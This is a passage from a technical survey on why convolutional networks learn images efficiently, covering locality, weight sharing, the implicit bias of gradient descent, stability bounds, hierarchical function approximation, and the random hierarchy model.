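Weight sharing does not help here, because the relevant bits never move, and the proof also works for an LCN. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz confirmed this with rows of MNIST digits labeled by the parity of the middle three. The CNN and the LCN did well at all lengths, with the LCN clearly better, while the FCN's accuracy had fallen to chance at 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the FCN did much better than both local networks on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

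Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that no architecture search can efficiently find the right wiring for their task if the order of the bits is unknown. The search would have to find the few relevant bits among d, a well-studied problem for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known when the paper appeared. An unknown order is less of an obstacle with photographs, because correlations between pixels reveal which ones are neighbors.

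Behboodi and Cesa bound the gap between training and test error for networks with one hidden layer. For many nonlinearities, their bounds depend on the norm of the filters and not on the number of pixels. Locality improves the bounds, but it also limits what a single layer can express, because of the uncertainty principle. On a ring of d pixels, the number of pixels a filter covers times the number of frequencies it contains is at least d, so a filter of 9 pixels on a ring of 1,024 contains at least 114 frequencies and cannot single out a narrow band. Behboodi and Cesa also find that some forms of weight sharing that are not equivariant give bounds similar to those for convolution. Part of the benefit of weight sharing may thus come simply from having fewer free weights, though similar upper bounds do not prove that the networks need equally many examples.

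### Exact learning curves for a single filter

The results so far are bounds, and most of them leave constants unspecified. In October 2026 Mori and Weber published a teacher-student model in which one can calculate the entire learning curve. The input has P positions on a ring, and each position p has a list x_p of D features, like the channels in a deeper layer of a CNN. The teacher is a convolutional network with a single filter that covers t positions:

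f(x) = g(λ_1) + … + g(λ_P), where λ_p = (w_1·x_p + … + w_t·x_{p+t−1})/√(tD).

Here w_1 to w_t are the parts of the filter, and g is a smooth S-shaped function. The features are Gaussian, and the values of the same feature at two different positions have correlation c. The labels have noise of variance σ².

One student is a CNN of the same form as the teacher, and the other is an LCN with a separate filter at each position. Both use filters that cover s positions, where s is at least t, and both train by SGD on a fresh example at every step. When D is large and P stays fixed, a small set of differential equations gives the exact error as a function of α = n/D, the number of examples per feature. Simulations already match the equations at D = 1,000.

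If the positions are uncorrelated (c = 0), the LCN follows the same learning curve as the CNN but needs exactly P times as many examples. Each example contributes P terms to the gradient of the CNN's shared filter, one from each position, while each of the LCN's filters receives only the term from its own position. The kernel results and those of Lahoti and colleagues give a similar factor as a bound or a limiting rate. Here the factor is exact throughout training, at any fixed learning rate, provided the two students start from matching weights. Random starting weights match closely enough when D is large. Mori and Weber also cite work by Waber and colleagues from the same month, in which data augmentation gives the same P-fold reduction in examples as weight sharing in a related model.

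The effect of locality depends on whether the student's filter covers the same number of positions as the teacher's. If it does, the CNN needs on the order of D examples to learn the teacher. If the student's filter is larger, the CNN needs on the order of D log D. Mori and Weber found these rates by solving the equations numerically and did not prove them.

The logarithm arises because the student has to settle on one of several equally good solutions. A filter that covers three positions can represent a teacher of size 1 in its left, middle or right part. Early in training the student aligns partly with all three, and it reaches a plateau where its left and right alignments are equal. A perfectly symmetric student would stay there. Random starting weights contain an asymmetry of about 1/√D, which grows as e^(κα) for some constant κ. The asymmetry becomes large when α is about (log D)/(2κ),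 and the student then settles on one solution. In this example the middle solution is also symmetric, yet the student never ended up there for large D.

An oversized filter harms generalization much less here than in kernel regression, because the student can learn to ignore the unnecessary positions. But this teacher is also far simpler than the random local functions in the kernel analysis, so the comparison shows what feature learning can achieve in a favorable case.

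### How correlated positions change the comparison

Neighboring parts of a photograph resemble each other, which can reduce or even reverse the advantage of weight sharing. In one of Mori and Weber's examples, with four positions, c = 0.5 and no label noise, the LCN learned faster than the CNN at the same learning rate, even without adjustment for the factor P.

The reversal is easiest to calculate late in training. Because of the label noise, SGD with a constant learning rate η never settles completely, and the error levels off at a noise floor. If η is small, the floors are

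CNN: (ησ²/π) [P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)]

LCN: (ησ²/π) P/√(1 + 2T)

where T measures the squared size of the teacher's weights. The size of the filters has no effect.

For P = 6, c = 0.5 and T = 1, the first term in the brackets is 6/√3 ≈ 3.46 and the second is 15/√3.75 ≈ 7.75. The CNN's error floor is the sum of both terms divided by π, or about 3.57 ησ². The LCN's is the first term divided by π, or about 1.10 ησ², so the CNN's floor is about 3.2 times as large. Doubling the number of positions to 12 doubles the LCN's floor to 2.21 ησ² but raises the CNN's to 13.05 ησ². Without correlation, the second term is zero and the two floors are equal.

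Both students make errors of the same typical size in λ_p at each position. The LCN's filters fluctuate independently, so their errors partly cancel in the sum over positions. The CNN applies the same slightly wrong filter everywhere, so if the inputs at different positions are similar, its errors are too, and they cancel less. Simulations with max(0, u) instead of the S-shaped function show the same pattern, as one would expect from this explanation.

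But using the same learning rate for both students puts the CNN at a disadvantage. It receives more gradient terms from each example, so it can learn quickly with a smaller η, which lowers the noise floor. Mori and Weber therefore also gave each student the constant learning rate that minimizes its error at the end of training. With these rates, the LCN has the lower error after short training, but the CNN has the lower error after long training. When the correlation is stronger, training must be longer before the CNN does better.

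With well-chosen learning rates, correlation of this kind gives the LCN only a brief advantage. For short training, Mori and Weber derive that the CNN overtakes the LCN when c is about c_0 α, and they give an explicit formula for c_0. This approximation is close to the boundary they find numerically. For P = 4, filters that cover one position, and T = σ = 1, the formula gives c_0 ≈ 0.24. At c = 0.5, the CNN should then overtake the LCN after about two examples per feature. The input has four dimensions per feature, so this is fewer examples than the input has dimensions.

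These calculations assume that every pair of positions has the same correlation, whereas in photographs the correlation weakens with distance. The differential equations also cover that case, but Mori and Weber leave it to future work. Their students also see each example only once, so they cannot overfit through repeated exposure to the same images, whereas networks in practice usually train on each image many times.

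## What training by gradient descent adds

Gradient descent favors some of the many solutions that fit a training set perfectly, even without an added penalty. This preference is called its implicit bias. The lower bounds for fully connected networks (FCNs) in the previous section used only the algorithm's rotation symmetry. For some simple networks, researchers can also work out which solution gradient descent reaches, and that solution depends on whether the layers are convolutional.

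### Equal expressive power, different solutions

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks with no nonlinearity between the layers. Such a network computes β·x for an image x, regardless of its depth, where β contains one number for each of the d pixels. A fully connected network (FCN) and a convolutional network (CNN) with filters as wide as the input can both produce every possible β, so any difference in the functions they learn must come from training.

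The networks learn to separate two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, by minimizing the sum of exp(−y β·x) over the training examples. If some β classifies every example correctly, scaling it up lowers the sum further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only the direction of β converges. Gunasekar and colleagues derive this direction in two steps.

1. Let w stand for all the weights. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate the gradient. The direction of w then approaches a stationary point of the following problem: make ‖w‖² as small as possible while keeping y β·x ≥ 1 for every example.
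2. To see what this means for β, one finds the smallest ‖w‖² with which the network can produce a given β.

For an FCN with L layers, the smallest value is L‖β‖^(2/L), which depends only on the ordinary length of β. Training therefore leads to the shortest β that meets the constraints. This is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and it is the same at every depth.

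For a CNN, the calculation uses the fact that convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients. Let β̂_k be the coefficient of β at frequency k. With two layers, its size is |a_k b_k|, where a_k and b_k are the two layers' own coefficients at that frequency. Since |a_k|² + |b_k|² is at least 2|a_k b_k|, the smallest ‖w‖² is

2(|β̂_1| + |β̂_2| + … + |β̂_d|).

Minimizing a sum of absolute values tends to set many of its terms to zero, so training the CNN tends to produce a β that contains few frequencies. With L layers, the terms become |β̂_k|^(2/L), which strengthens this effect as L grows. For more than two layers, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training approaches a stationary point of this penalty, which may not be the minimum.

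The result assumes that the training loss goes to zero and that the direction of the weights converges, and it describes the limit of infinite training. The architecture can also affect the path taken during training. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) includes a regression example in which fully connected and convolutional linear networks start from the same linear predictor β but follow different paths.

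### Small filters weaken the preference for few frequencies

Real CNNs use small filters. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the smallest ‖w‖² for two-layer linear CNNs with filters of any size s. The table applies their formulas to a ring of 1,024 pixels and two choices of β, both of length 1. One has all its weight on a single pixel and contains all frequencies equally, while the other has the same weight on every pixel and contains only frequency zero.

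| Filter size s | Smallest ‖w‖², single pixel | Smallest ‖w‖², all pixels equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 9 | 64 | 21.3 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 2 |

With filters of size 1, the penalty depends only on the length of β, as in an FCN. With filters of size s, the smallest ‖w‖² for two β of the same length can differ by at most a factor of √s, which is 3 for nine-pixel filters and 32 for filters as wide as the ring. The preference for few frequencies is therefore strong mainly when filters are much larger than usual.

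Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that the number of channels in the convolutional layer does not affect this penalty if the input has a single channel. They found the same when they trained nonlinear networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. With 3 by 3 filters, ‖w‖² ended at about 4.95 whether the network had one channel or eight.

These results show that the same training method can have different biases in different architectures. They have little bearing on object recognition, which linear classifiers do poorly.

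### Why weight sharing has no effect with infinitely many channels

A CNN and a locally connected network (LCN) have the same kernel in the limit of infinitely many channels, unless they have pooling. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, show why for Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of all possible weight settings, with those that fit the training data counting more. In that limit, this averaging is equivalent to kernel regression, and the kernel K(x, x′) is the average of f(x)f(x′) over random weights, where f is the network's output.

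Suppose that the last layer has a separate weight v_{i,c} for each position i and channel c:

f(x) = Σ_i Σ_c v_{i,c} h_{i,c}(x),

where h_{i,c}(x) is the activity of the layer below. Multiplying f(x) by f(x′) gives terms that contain the product of two of these weights. The weights are independent and have mean zero, so a term averages to zero unless both weights are the same one. What remains is the product of the activities for x and x′ at the same position. Weight sharing affects only how activities at different positions are related, and none of those terms survive. The same argument applies to every earlier layer, so the kernels of the CNN and the LCN are identical.

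With global average pooling, the last layer uses one weight per channel for all positions, so products of activities at different positions no longer average to zero in a CNN. They still do in an LCN, because its filters at different positions are independent. Pooling therefore helps an infinitely wide CNN but not an infinitely wide LCN.

Novak and colleagues compared infinite networks with ordinary ones trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The table shows the percentage test error on CIFAR-10 for the best networks of each type that fitted the training set perfectly.

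| Architecture | Infinite, Bayesian | Finite, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | 41.06 | 45.52 |
| CNN without pooling | 32.86 | 24.76 |
| CNN with pooling | 22.57 | 14.85 |

Without pooling, the finite CNN made about a quarter fewer errors than the infinite one, but only with a large learning rate. With a small learning rate, its error was 33.31%, about the same as the infinite CNN's. Novak and colleagues found no such advantage for finite FCNs or LCNs, and conjecture that equivariance explains the CNN's advantage.

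Kernel theories therefore underestimate the benefit of weight sharing. A network learns a shared filter faster, as the previous section describes, but this effect is absent in an infinite Bayesian network.

### Stability as a penalty on memorizing

The learning rate also limits which solutions gradient descent can reach. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows if λ is greater than 2/η. The relevant curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In practice, sharpness usually rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, a state called the edge of stability.

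Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, study all networks whose sharpness is at most 2/η. Their networks have one hidden layer, J patches of m pixels each, shared weights and global average pooling:

f(x) = Σ_k v_k (1/J) Σ_j max(0, w_k·x_(j) − b_k) + constant.

They prove that the stability condition implies

Σ_k |v_k| ‖w_k‖ g_k ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2 × training loss),

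where R is an upper bound on the length of the input images. This limits the size of each unit's weights, and more strictly when the learning rate is larger. The factor g_k depends on how unit k responds to the collection of all patches in the training set. Let X be a random patch from this collection, and let p be the fraction of patches that activate the unit. Then g_k is the unit's average response, after rescaling w_k to length 1, multiplied by

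√(p² + ‖average of X, counting inactive patches as zero‖²).

A unit that responds to many patches has a large g_k and must keep its weights small, but a unit that responds to only one of N patches has a g_k of order 1/N², so its weights can be very large. A network needs such a unit to memorize one training label, so the condition prevents memorization only if single patches are hard to isolate.

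For an FCN, the "patch" is the whole image. If the images lie on a high-dimensional sphere, a hyperplane can separate any one of them from the rest, so the stability condition gives no useful guarantee. Small patches of the same images cluster near the origin, and few of them can be separated from the rest this way. For example, a 9-pixel patch from a 1,024-pixel image of length 1 has a typical length of about 0.09.

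Liang and colleagues prove that, for images distributed uniformly on the sphere, the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6 + O(m/d)), up to logarithmic factors. For m = 9 and d = 1,024, their full formula gives an exponent of −0.166, so halving the bound takes about 65 times as much data. In simulations the gap shrank faster, as n^(−0.34) for d = 100 and n^(−0.86) for d = 400. The gap for an FCN with only 10 inputs barely shrank, scaling as n^(−0.03).

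The constants in this guarantee depend on d, so it avoids the curse of dimensionality only in the exponent. It also bounds the generalization gap rather than the test error, and a network that always gives the same output has almost no gap either. However, it requires no assumption about the labels, whereas the kernel results required the target to be local. Liang and colleagues prove a similar result without weight sharing, so the effect comes from locality.

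Locality is not always enough. Suppose that no training patch is longer than 1 and that every image with a nonzero label contains a patch of length 1 that occurs nowhere else in the training set. Then some network with at most n units fits all the labels, even random ones, and has a sharpness of at most

1 + (D² + 2/J²)/n,

where D is the largest size of a label. With 1,000 images and labels of ±1, that is at most 1.003, while a learning rate of 0.2 allows a sharpness of 10. In an experiment with random patches of equal length, gradient descent did memorize noisy labels while the sharpness hovered around the threshold.

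Liang and colleagues then examined ten million 3 by 3 patches from CIFAR-10. Each patch contains 27 numbers, but 3 directions account for 90% of the variance. Whole images contain 3,072 numbers each, and more than 100 directions are needed to account for 90% of their variance. As a more direct test, they measured the smallest group of points, including a given point, that a hyperplane can separate from the rest. Typical patches were much harder to isolate in this way than typical images. On CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, a two-layer CNN stopped improving its fit near the noise level, while a fully connected network of the same width went on to fit the noise. Both had reached the edge of stability. This matches the theory's prediction, though photographs are not uniformly distributed on a sphere and the theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer.

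### Can a network learn to be convolutional?

If convolution suits images, an FCN might learn it from the data. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network needs the convolutional constraint throughout training. They trained a three-layer CNN on CIFAR-10, converted it at various points in training into an FCN that computed the same function, and continued training with all weights free to change.

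The CNN reached about 72% accuracy, and an ordinary FCN of the same size reached about 55% to 57.5% (the paper gives both figures). An FCN converted from an untrained CNN reached 62.5%. Converting after about 20 passes through the training set produced an FCN that did better than the CNN. All the converted networks stayed close to local, with weights outside the original patches making up at most 8% of the total norm, compared with about 97% in the ordinary FCN. These extra weights were useless on their own, but they added faint templates of whole objects to the local features.

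FCNs therefore have good solutions near the convolutional ones. Gradient descent stays close to these solutions if it starts there, but it doesn't find them from the usual random start.

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained matched networks on CIFAR-10 to measure how much each part of the constraint contributes. The table gives test accuracy in percent after 4,000 passes through the data. The last two layers are fully connected in every network.

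| Other layers | CNN | LCN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87.05 | 85.86 | 78.63 |
| Eight | 89.79 | 86.07 | 63.62 |

Locality added about 7 points in the shallow network and 22 in the deep one, while weight sharing added about 1 point in the shallow network and 4 in the deep one. The figures for weight sharing may be too low, because the networks had no global pooling and were trained on augmented images.

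Neyshabur then trained the shallow FCN with β-LASSO, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights and sets small ones to zero. The network reached 85.19%, close to the LCN. It learned local first-layer filters but not weight sharing. The filters skipped some pixels within each neighborhood, presumably because adjacent pixels carry similar information. β-LASSO uses no information about where the pixels are, so scrambling them in the same way in every image would not change the result.

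Gradient descent can also produce local filters without such a penalty if the images have the right statistics. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a two-layer FCN to distinguish two kinds of artificial image, one varying over shorter distances than the other. The images had sharp edges, and their statistics were the same at every position. About half of the hidden units came to respond to small regions that together covered the image, and their filters resembled those of a CNN trained on the same task.

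Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same correlations between pixels but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but the weights formed waves across the whole image instead of local filters. Pairwise correlations are therefore not enough for this network to learn local filters without the higher-order structure that edges create, which photographs also have. Learning this way can take a lot of data. Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million examples for one demonstration with 400-pixel images.

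### How much data can replace the built-in structure

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested how far ordinary FCNs improve with more data. They pre-trained them on ImageNet-21k, about 12 million labeled images, then fine-tuned them on smaller data sets. The table compares the FCNs' test accuracy, in percent, with that of ResNet18, a standard CNN, trained only on the smaller data sets.

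| Data set | FCN, no pre-training | FCN, pre-trained | ResNet18, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 31.2 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet | 31.7 | 43.3 | 69.7 |

On three of the four data sets, pre-training made up for the missing structure. On ImageNet, the FCN remained 26 points behind, partly because Bachmann and colleagues shrank its images to 64 by 64 pixels. But the comparison favors the FCN in one respect, since ResNet18 had no pre-training.

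Even with 12 million images, pre-training needed data augmentation to work well. A smaller FCN reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its pre-training included flipped, cropped and blended images, but only 69.9% when it did not. The cropped images gave the FCN a way to learn part of the shift symmetry that is built into a CNN.

More recent results also suggest that built-in structure matters less as the amount of data grows. In the 2026 experiments by Hölzl and colleagues, for example, the advantage of rotation equivariance shrank with more data. Both of their networks were convolutional, however, so the experiments did not test convolution itself.

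Evidence on locality comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which these networks became more accurate as the patches shrank, even down to single pixels. A transformer with single-pixel patches still shares weights across positions, but its architecture no longer groups neighboring pixels. The improvement may come from the extra computation that smaller patches require. Still, if these networks depended on built-in grouping, their accuracy should have fallen when the patches shrank to single pixels.

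## Why depth suits hierarchical functions

One layer of small filters can only add up evidence from separate patches, but the label of an image usually depends on how the patches fit together. Further layers let a network combine patches into parts and parts into objects. A CNN needs a certain depth for its output to depend on every pixel, and Wang and Wu prove that this depth is also enough to approximate any continuous function of the pixels. With filters of size 2 and a stride of 2, ten layers are enough for 1,024 pixels. A fully connected network can also approximate any such function with one hidden layer. The advantage of depth is therefore that a deep network can need far fewer units than a shallow one when the function has a hierarchical structure.

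### Trees of local functions

A function is hierarchically local if it is a tree of functions that each take a few neighboring inputs. With eight inputs and two branches at every node, it has the form

f(x_1, …, x_8) = h_7(h_5(h_1(x_1, x_2), h_2(x_3, x_4)), h_6(h_3(x_5, x_6), h_4(x_7, x_8))).

Each of the constituent functions h_1 to h_7 passes a single number up the tree. Unlike a sum over patches, f can depend on combinations of distant inputs, but only through these numbers.

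Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, compare two ways of approximating such a function to within ε for every input. One is a shallow network with a single hidden layer. The other is a deep network with the same tree structure as f and a small shallow network at each node. If the constituent functions have m bounded derivatives, the numbers of units that guarantee this accuracy for d inputs are of the order of

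shallow: ε^(−d/m)

deep: (d − 1) ε^(−2/m).

For d = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 10^8 units for the shallow network and 7 × 100 = 700 for the deep one. With 1,024 inputs, the numbers are 10^1,024 and 102,300.

The proof applies the shallow result to each node separately. A node has two inputs, so it needs about ε^(−2/m) units, and the tree has d − 1 nodes. The proof must also show that errors stay small as they pass up the tree. Suppose a node should compute h from the outputs of two nodes below it, and the network approximates all three functions to within ε. The upper node computes only an approximation of h, which adds an error of at most ε whatever the inputs are. Its inputs are also slightly wrong, but because h is smooth, this changes the output only slightly. Mhaskar and Poggio scale the functions so that the sizes of their derivatives add up to at most 1, which keeps an input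 error of ε from growing. Each level of the tree then adds at most ε to the error, for a total of at most 3ε with eight inputs. The count of 700 leaves out this factor and other constants.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that the deep network only has to contain the tree among its connections, not match it exactly.

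### What the comparison leaves open

A shallow network needs the 10^8 units for the hardest function of eight inputs with one derivative. That function may not have a tree structure, and a shallow network could need fewer units for a particular function that does. Poggio and colleagues therefore also cite specific functions for which other researchers have proved an exponential gap between shallow and deep networks.

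The required network size depends strongly on the number of inputs per node. A 3 by 3 filter has nine inputs even with a single channel, so each node needs about ε^(−9/m) units. With ε = 0.1, that is a billion units per node for m = 1 and ten for m = 9. The theorem guarantees a network of practical size only if the constituent functions are very smooth or depend on few of their inputs.

The theorem's smoothness requirement also keeps it from applying to every continuous function. Kolmogorov and Arnold showed that every continuous function of d inputs is a composition of sums and functions of one variable, but those one-variable functions are generally too rough for the theorem. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) notes that they do not lead to optimal approximation rates.

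Local connections lower the exponent from d/m to 2/m. Weight sharing adds much less, because it reduces the number of separate weights but leaves the exponent unchanged. If all nodes on the same level compute the same function, the tree for eight inputs contains three different functions instead of seven, and the tree for 1,024 inputs contains 10 instead of 1,023. As a check, Poggio and colleagues trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with and without weight sharing, and both clearly beat fully connected networks.

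Whether image labels are functions of this kind is a separate question. Mhaskar and Poggio argue that they are, because objects consist of parts that resemble small objects, and because a visual algorithm should still work on a larger image once it has more of the same building blocks. These are reasons to expect a hierarchy, but they don't establish that the constituent functions are smooth or have few inputs.

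### How pooling decides which pixels can interact

The pooling windows in a CNN define its tree by determining which positions the network combines first. In *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, Cohen and Shashua (2016) show how the choice of windows limits the interactions a network can represent between groups of pixels.

They measure interaction by the separation rank. Split the pixels into two groups, I and J. The separation rank of a function f is the smallest number R for which

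f(x) = g_1(x_I) g′_1(x_J) + … + g_R(x_I) g′_R(x_J),

where x_I and x_J are the pixels in each group. A rank of 1 means that f is a product of two separate functions, so it cannot take into account whether the two groups fit together.

Take f = (x_1 + x_2)(x_3 + x_4). If one group contains pixels 1 and 2 and the other contains pixels 3 and 4, the rank is 1. If the groups are instead {1, 3} and {2, 4}, multiplying out gives

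x_1x_3 + x_1x_4 + x_3x_2 + x_2x_4,

and no sum of fewer than four products will do. This split cuts through both pairs, so each pair contributes a factor of 2 to the rank.

Cohen and Shashua study networks that pool by multiplying the values in each window. With 2 by 2 windows, a 32 by 32 image has 256 windows in the first pooling layer. Splitting the pixels like the black and white squares of a checkerboard cuts through all 256 windows, and the rank can reach at least 2^256 even if each layer has only two channels. Splitting the image into top and bottom halves cuts through none of them. The output is a weighted sum over the channels of the last hidden layer, and each term is a product of four numbers, one per quadrant. Each product separates into a top and a bottom factor, so with 128 channels the rank is at most 128.

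Standard pooling windows favor interactions between neighboring pixels, which suits photographs. If each window groups a pixel with its mirror images across the horizontal and vertical axes, the split into top and bottom halves cuts through every window, and the rank for that split can be exponentially large. A shallow network with global pooling favors no particular split, because its rank is at most its number of channels for every split. It therefore needs exponentially many channels to reproduce almost any function of the deep network. These results hold with or without weight sharing.

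Cohen and Shashua tested the two layouts on images of random blobs with holes. Networks with square windows were better at judging how solid a blob was, which depends on neighboring pixels, while those with mirrored windows were better at judging its left-right symmetry. The same happened in networks with the usual max(0, u) nonlinearity and average or maximum pooling, which the theorem does not cover. The advantage of depth is known to be weaker for these standard networks because, according to *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017), only some of the functions a deep network can compute require an exponentially large shallow one.

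### A condition on the data

Separation rank describes what a network can represent. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, use a related quantity, entanglement, to describe which data suit such a network. Entanglement comes from quantum physics, where it measures the dependence between two groups of particles. For a data set with N features and labels y = ±1, calculating entanglement takes three steps.

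1. Multiply the label by one component of each feature and average over the data. Doing this for every choice of components gives a large array, the data tensor.
2. Split the features into two groups and arrange the array as a matrix, with one group indexing the rows and the other the columns.
3. Compute the singular values σ_i of the matrix and let ρ_i be σ_i² divided by the sum of all the squares. The entanglement is −Σ ρ_i ln ρ_i.

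The entanglement is zero if the matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and at most ln 2 if the two groups are independent once the label is known.

Repeatedly halving the sequence of features produces contiguous blocks, and each relevant split separates one block from all the other features. Alexander and colleagues prove that a tree-shaped network with R channels per layer can fit the data tensor well only if the entanglement is low for all these splits, and that it can do so whenever the entanglement is low enough. Low entanglement is necessary because everything a block contributes has to pass through R channels, which allow an entanglement of at most ln R.

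They describe this condition as necessary and sufficient, but the two thresholds are far apart. With 1,024 features of two components each, R = 1,000 and a permitted error of 0.1, a good fit is impossible if the entanglement between the two halves exceeds about 79. The condition guarantees a good fit only if the entanglement is below about 0.000008. A random tensor has an entanglement of about 354 or more on average, so the condition does rule out unstructured data. Between the two thresholds, entanglement alone does not determine whether a good fit is possible. Alexander and colleagues show that some such gap is unavoidable, but that examining the individual singular values can close much of it.

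They tested the idea on recordings of spoken words by swapping randomly chosen positions, using the same swaps for every recording. With more swaps, entanglement rose and the accuracy of three types of local network fell. They then tried to undo a complete shuffle by repeatedly splitting the features into halves that were as weakly correlated with each other as possible. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

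| Network | Original order | Shuffled | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 59.8 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| S4 (a recurrent network) | 69.6 | 9.4 | 30.1 |
| Local attention | 48.1 | 7.8 | 12.9 |

Rearranging the features recovered about a quarter of the CNN's lost accuracy. Alexander and colleagues suspect that translation invariance, which their theory leaves out, accounts for some of the rest. If so, entanglement is not the only cause of the drop after shuffling.

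### Error rates that do not depend on image size

Statisticians have used the approximation results to study how many examples learning requires. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proves that sparsely connected deep networks learn compositions of functions at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. This rate depends on the smoothness and number of inputs of the functions being composed. Wavelet methods, which do not adapt to the composition, learn more slowly. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) emphasizes that deep networks still suffer from the curse of dimensionality without an assumption of this kind about the target function's structure.

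Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers*, adapt this approach to CNNs. In their model, an object can appear anywhere, and the probability that an image contains it is the maximum over all positions of the probability that it is there. A tree computes the probability at each position by combining four neighboring regions at a time, using functions of smoothness p_1. A final function of smoothness p_2 can combine d* such detectors. With n training images, the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible one shrinks, up to a logarithmic factor, at least as fast as the slower of

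n^(−p_1/(2p_1 + 4)) and n^(−p_2/(2p_2 + d*)).

The number of pixels does not appear in either exponent. If p_1 and p_2 are 1 and d* is at most 4, the gap shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data for images of any size.

### Scrambling the hierarchy

If CNNs do well on photographs because of hierarchical locality, they should lose their advantage when that structure is removed. Deza, Liao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020). They applied the same rearrangement of pixels to every training and test image, so no information was lost. They did this in stages, starting either by moving large blocks or by scrambling the pixels within small blocks.

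On unscrambled images, a deep CNN recognized objects better than fully connected networks with as many weights. Its advantage shrank as the scrambling increased, in both orders, and vanished when the images were fully scrambled. The fully connected networks did equally well at every stage, as expected, because they have no information about which pixels are neighbors. A CNN with about 6,000 weights roughly matched the much larger fully connected networks on unscrambled images.

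Estimating the average color of the same images requires no hierarchy, and shallow fully connected networks did it more accurately than CNNs. CNNs were slightly better at classifying artificial textures made from the images, but scrambling hardly affected them. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because texture is supposed to depend on local features, which full scrambling also destroys. The networks may have relied on color, which scrambling preserves.

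The experiment is evidence that a CNN's advantage depends on the task as well as the images. It is weaker evidence that hierarchy matters, because full scrambling also removes simple locality and translation symmetry.

### A good network may be hard to find

The most serious objection to all these theorems is that even if a suitable network exists, gradient descent may not be able to find it from a reasonable number of examples. Deza and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation theorems do not address what networks can learn. The statistical theorems do account for the number of examples, but they assume an idealized learner that finds the best fit among all networks of a given shape.

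Poggio and colleagues call the product x_1x_2⋯x_d the prototypical compositional function, and a binary tree computes it with d − 1 multiplications. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used this kind of label, with each input 1 or −1 at random, in their argument against fully connected networks, but it is a problem for the tree too. Multiplying x_1 by x_2 is the right first step, but the result is uncorrelated with the label, so a network cannot use such correlations to learn the tree one level at a time.

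A network with the right tree does not necessarily learn efficiently either. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that, in the kernel regime, some targets with the same hierarchy as the network still require an amount of data exponential in the size of the image. Training also does not reliably create the tree when it is missing. In a preliminary experiment, Deza and colleagues started a fully connected network as a CNN with a few random long-range connections added, and gradient descent strengthened those connections instead of removing them.

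Learning is easier when the intermediate features have a detectable effect on the data. Favero studies simple hierarchical grammars with this property and finds that the number of examples needed to learn them grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data.

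## How convolutional networks learn hierarchical data

Deep networks can learn some hierarchical tasks from few examples because small parts of the input are correlated with the label. A network can use these correlations to identify which parts are interchangeable, and treating those parts alike leaves it a much smaller problem to solve. The random hierarchy model is an artificial grammar with this property, and it is simple enough to calculate how many examples learning this way requires.

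### The random hierarchy model

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) generate each input from a tree with its label at the top. The label is one of n_c classes. Each class can produce m different groups of s high-level features, each of these features can produce m groups of s features on the level below, and so on for L levels. Every level has its own vocabulary of v features. The features on the lowest level form the input, a row of d = s^L symbols.

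The m groups that the same feature can produce are called synonyms. To generate an example, one picks a class at random and then picks one of the m rules at random for the class and for every feature below it. The rules are also chosen at random, but only once for the whole data set. The only restriction is that no group can come from two different features, so each input has exactly one label.

A small grammar has two classes, two levels, groups of two and two synonyms per feature. The high-level features are P, Q and R, and the input symbols are a, b and c. One possible set of rules is:

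| Symbol | Can produce |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | PQ or RP |
| Class 2 | PR or QQ |
| P | ab or ca |
| Q | bb or ac |
| R | cb or ba |

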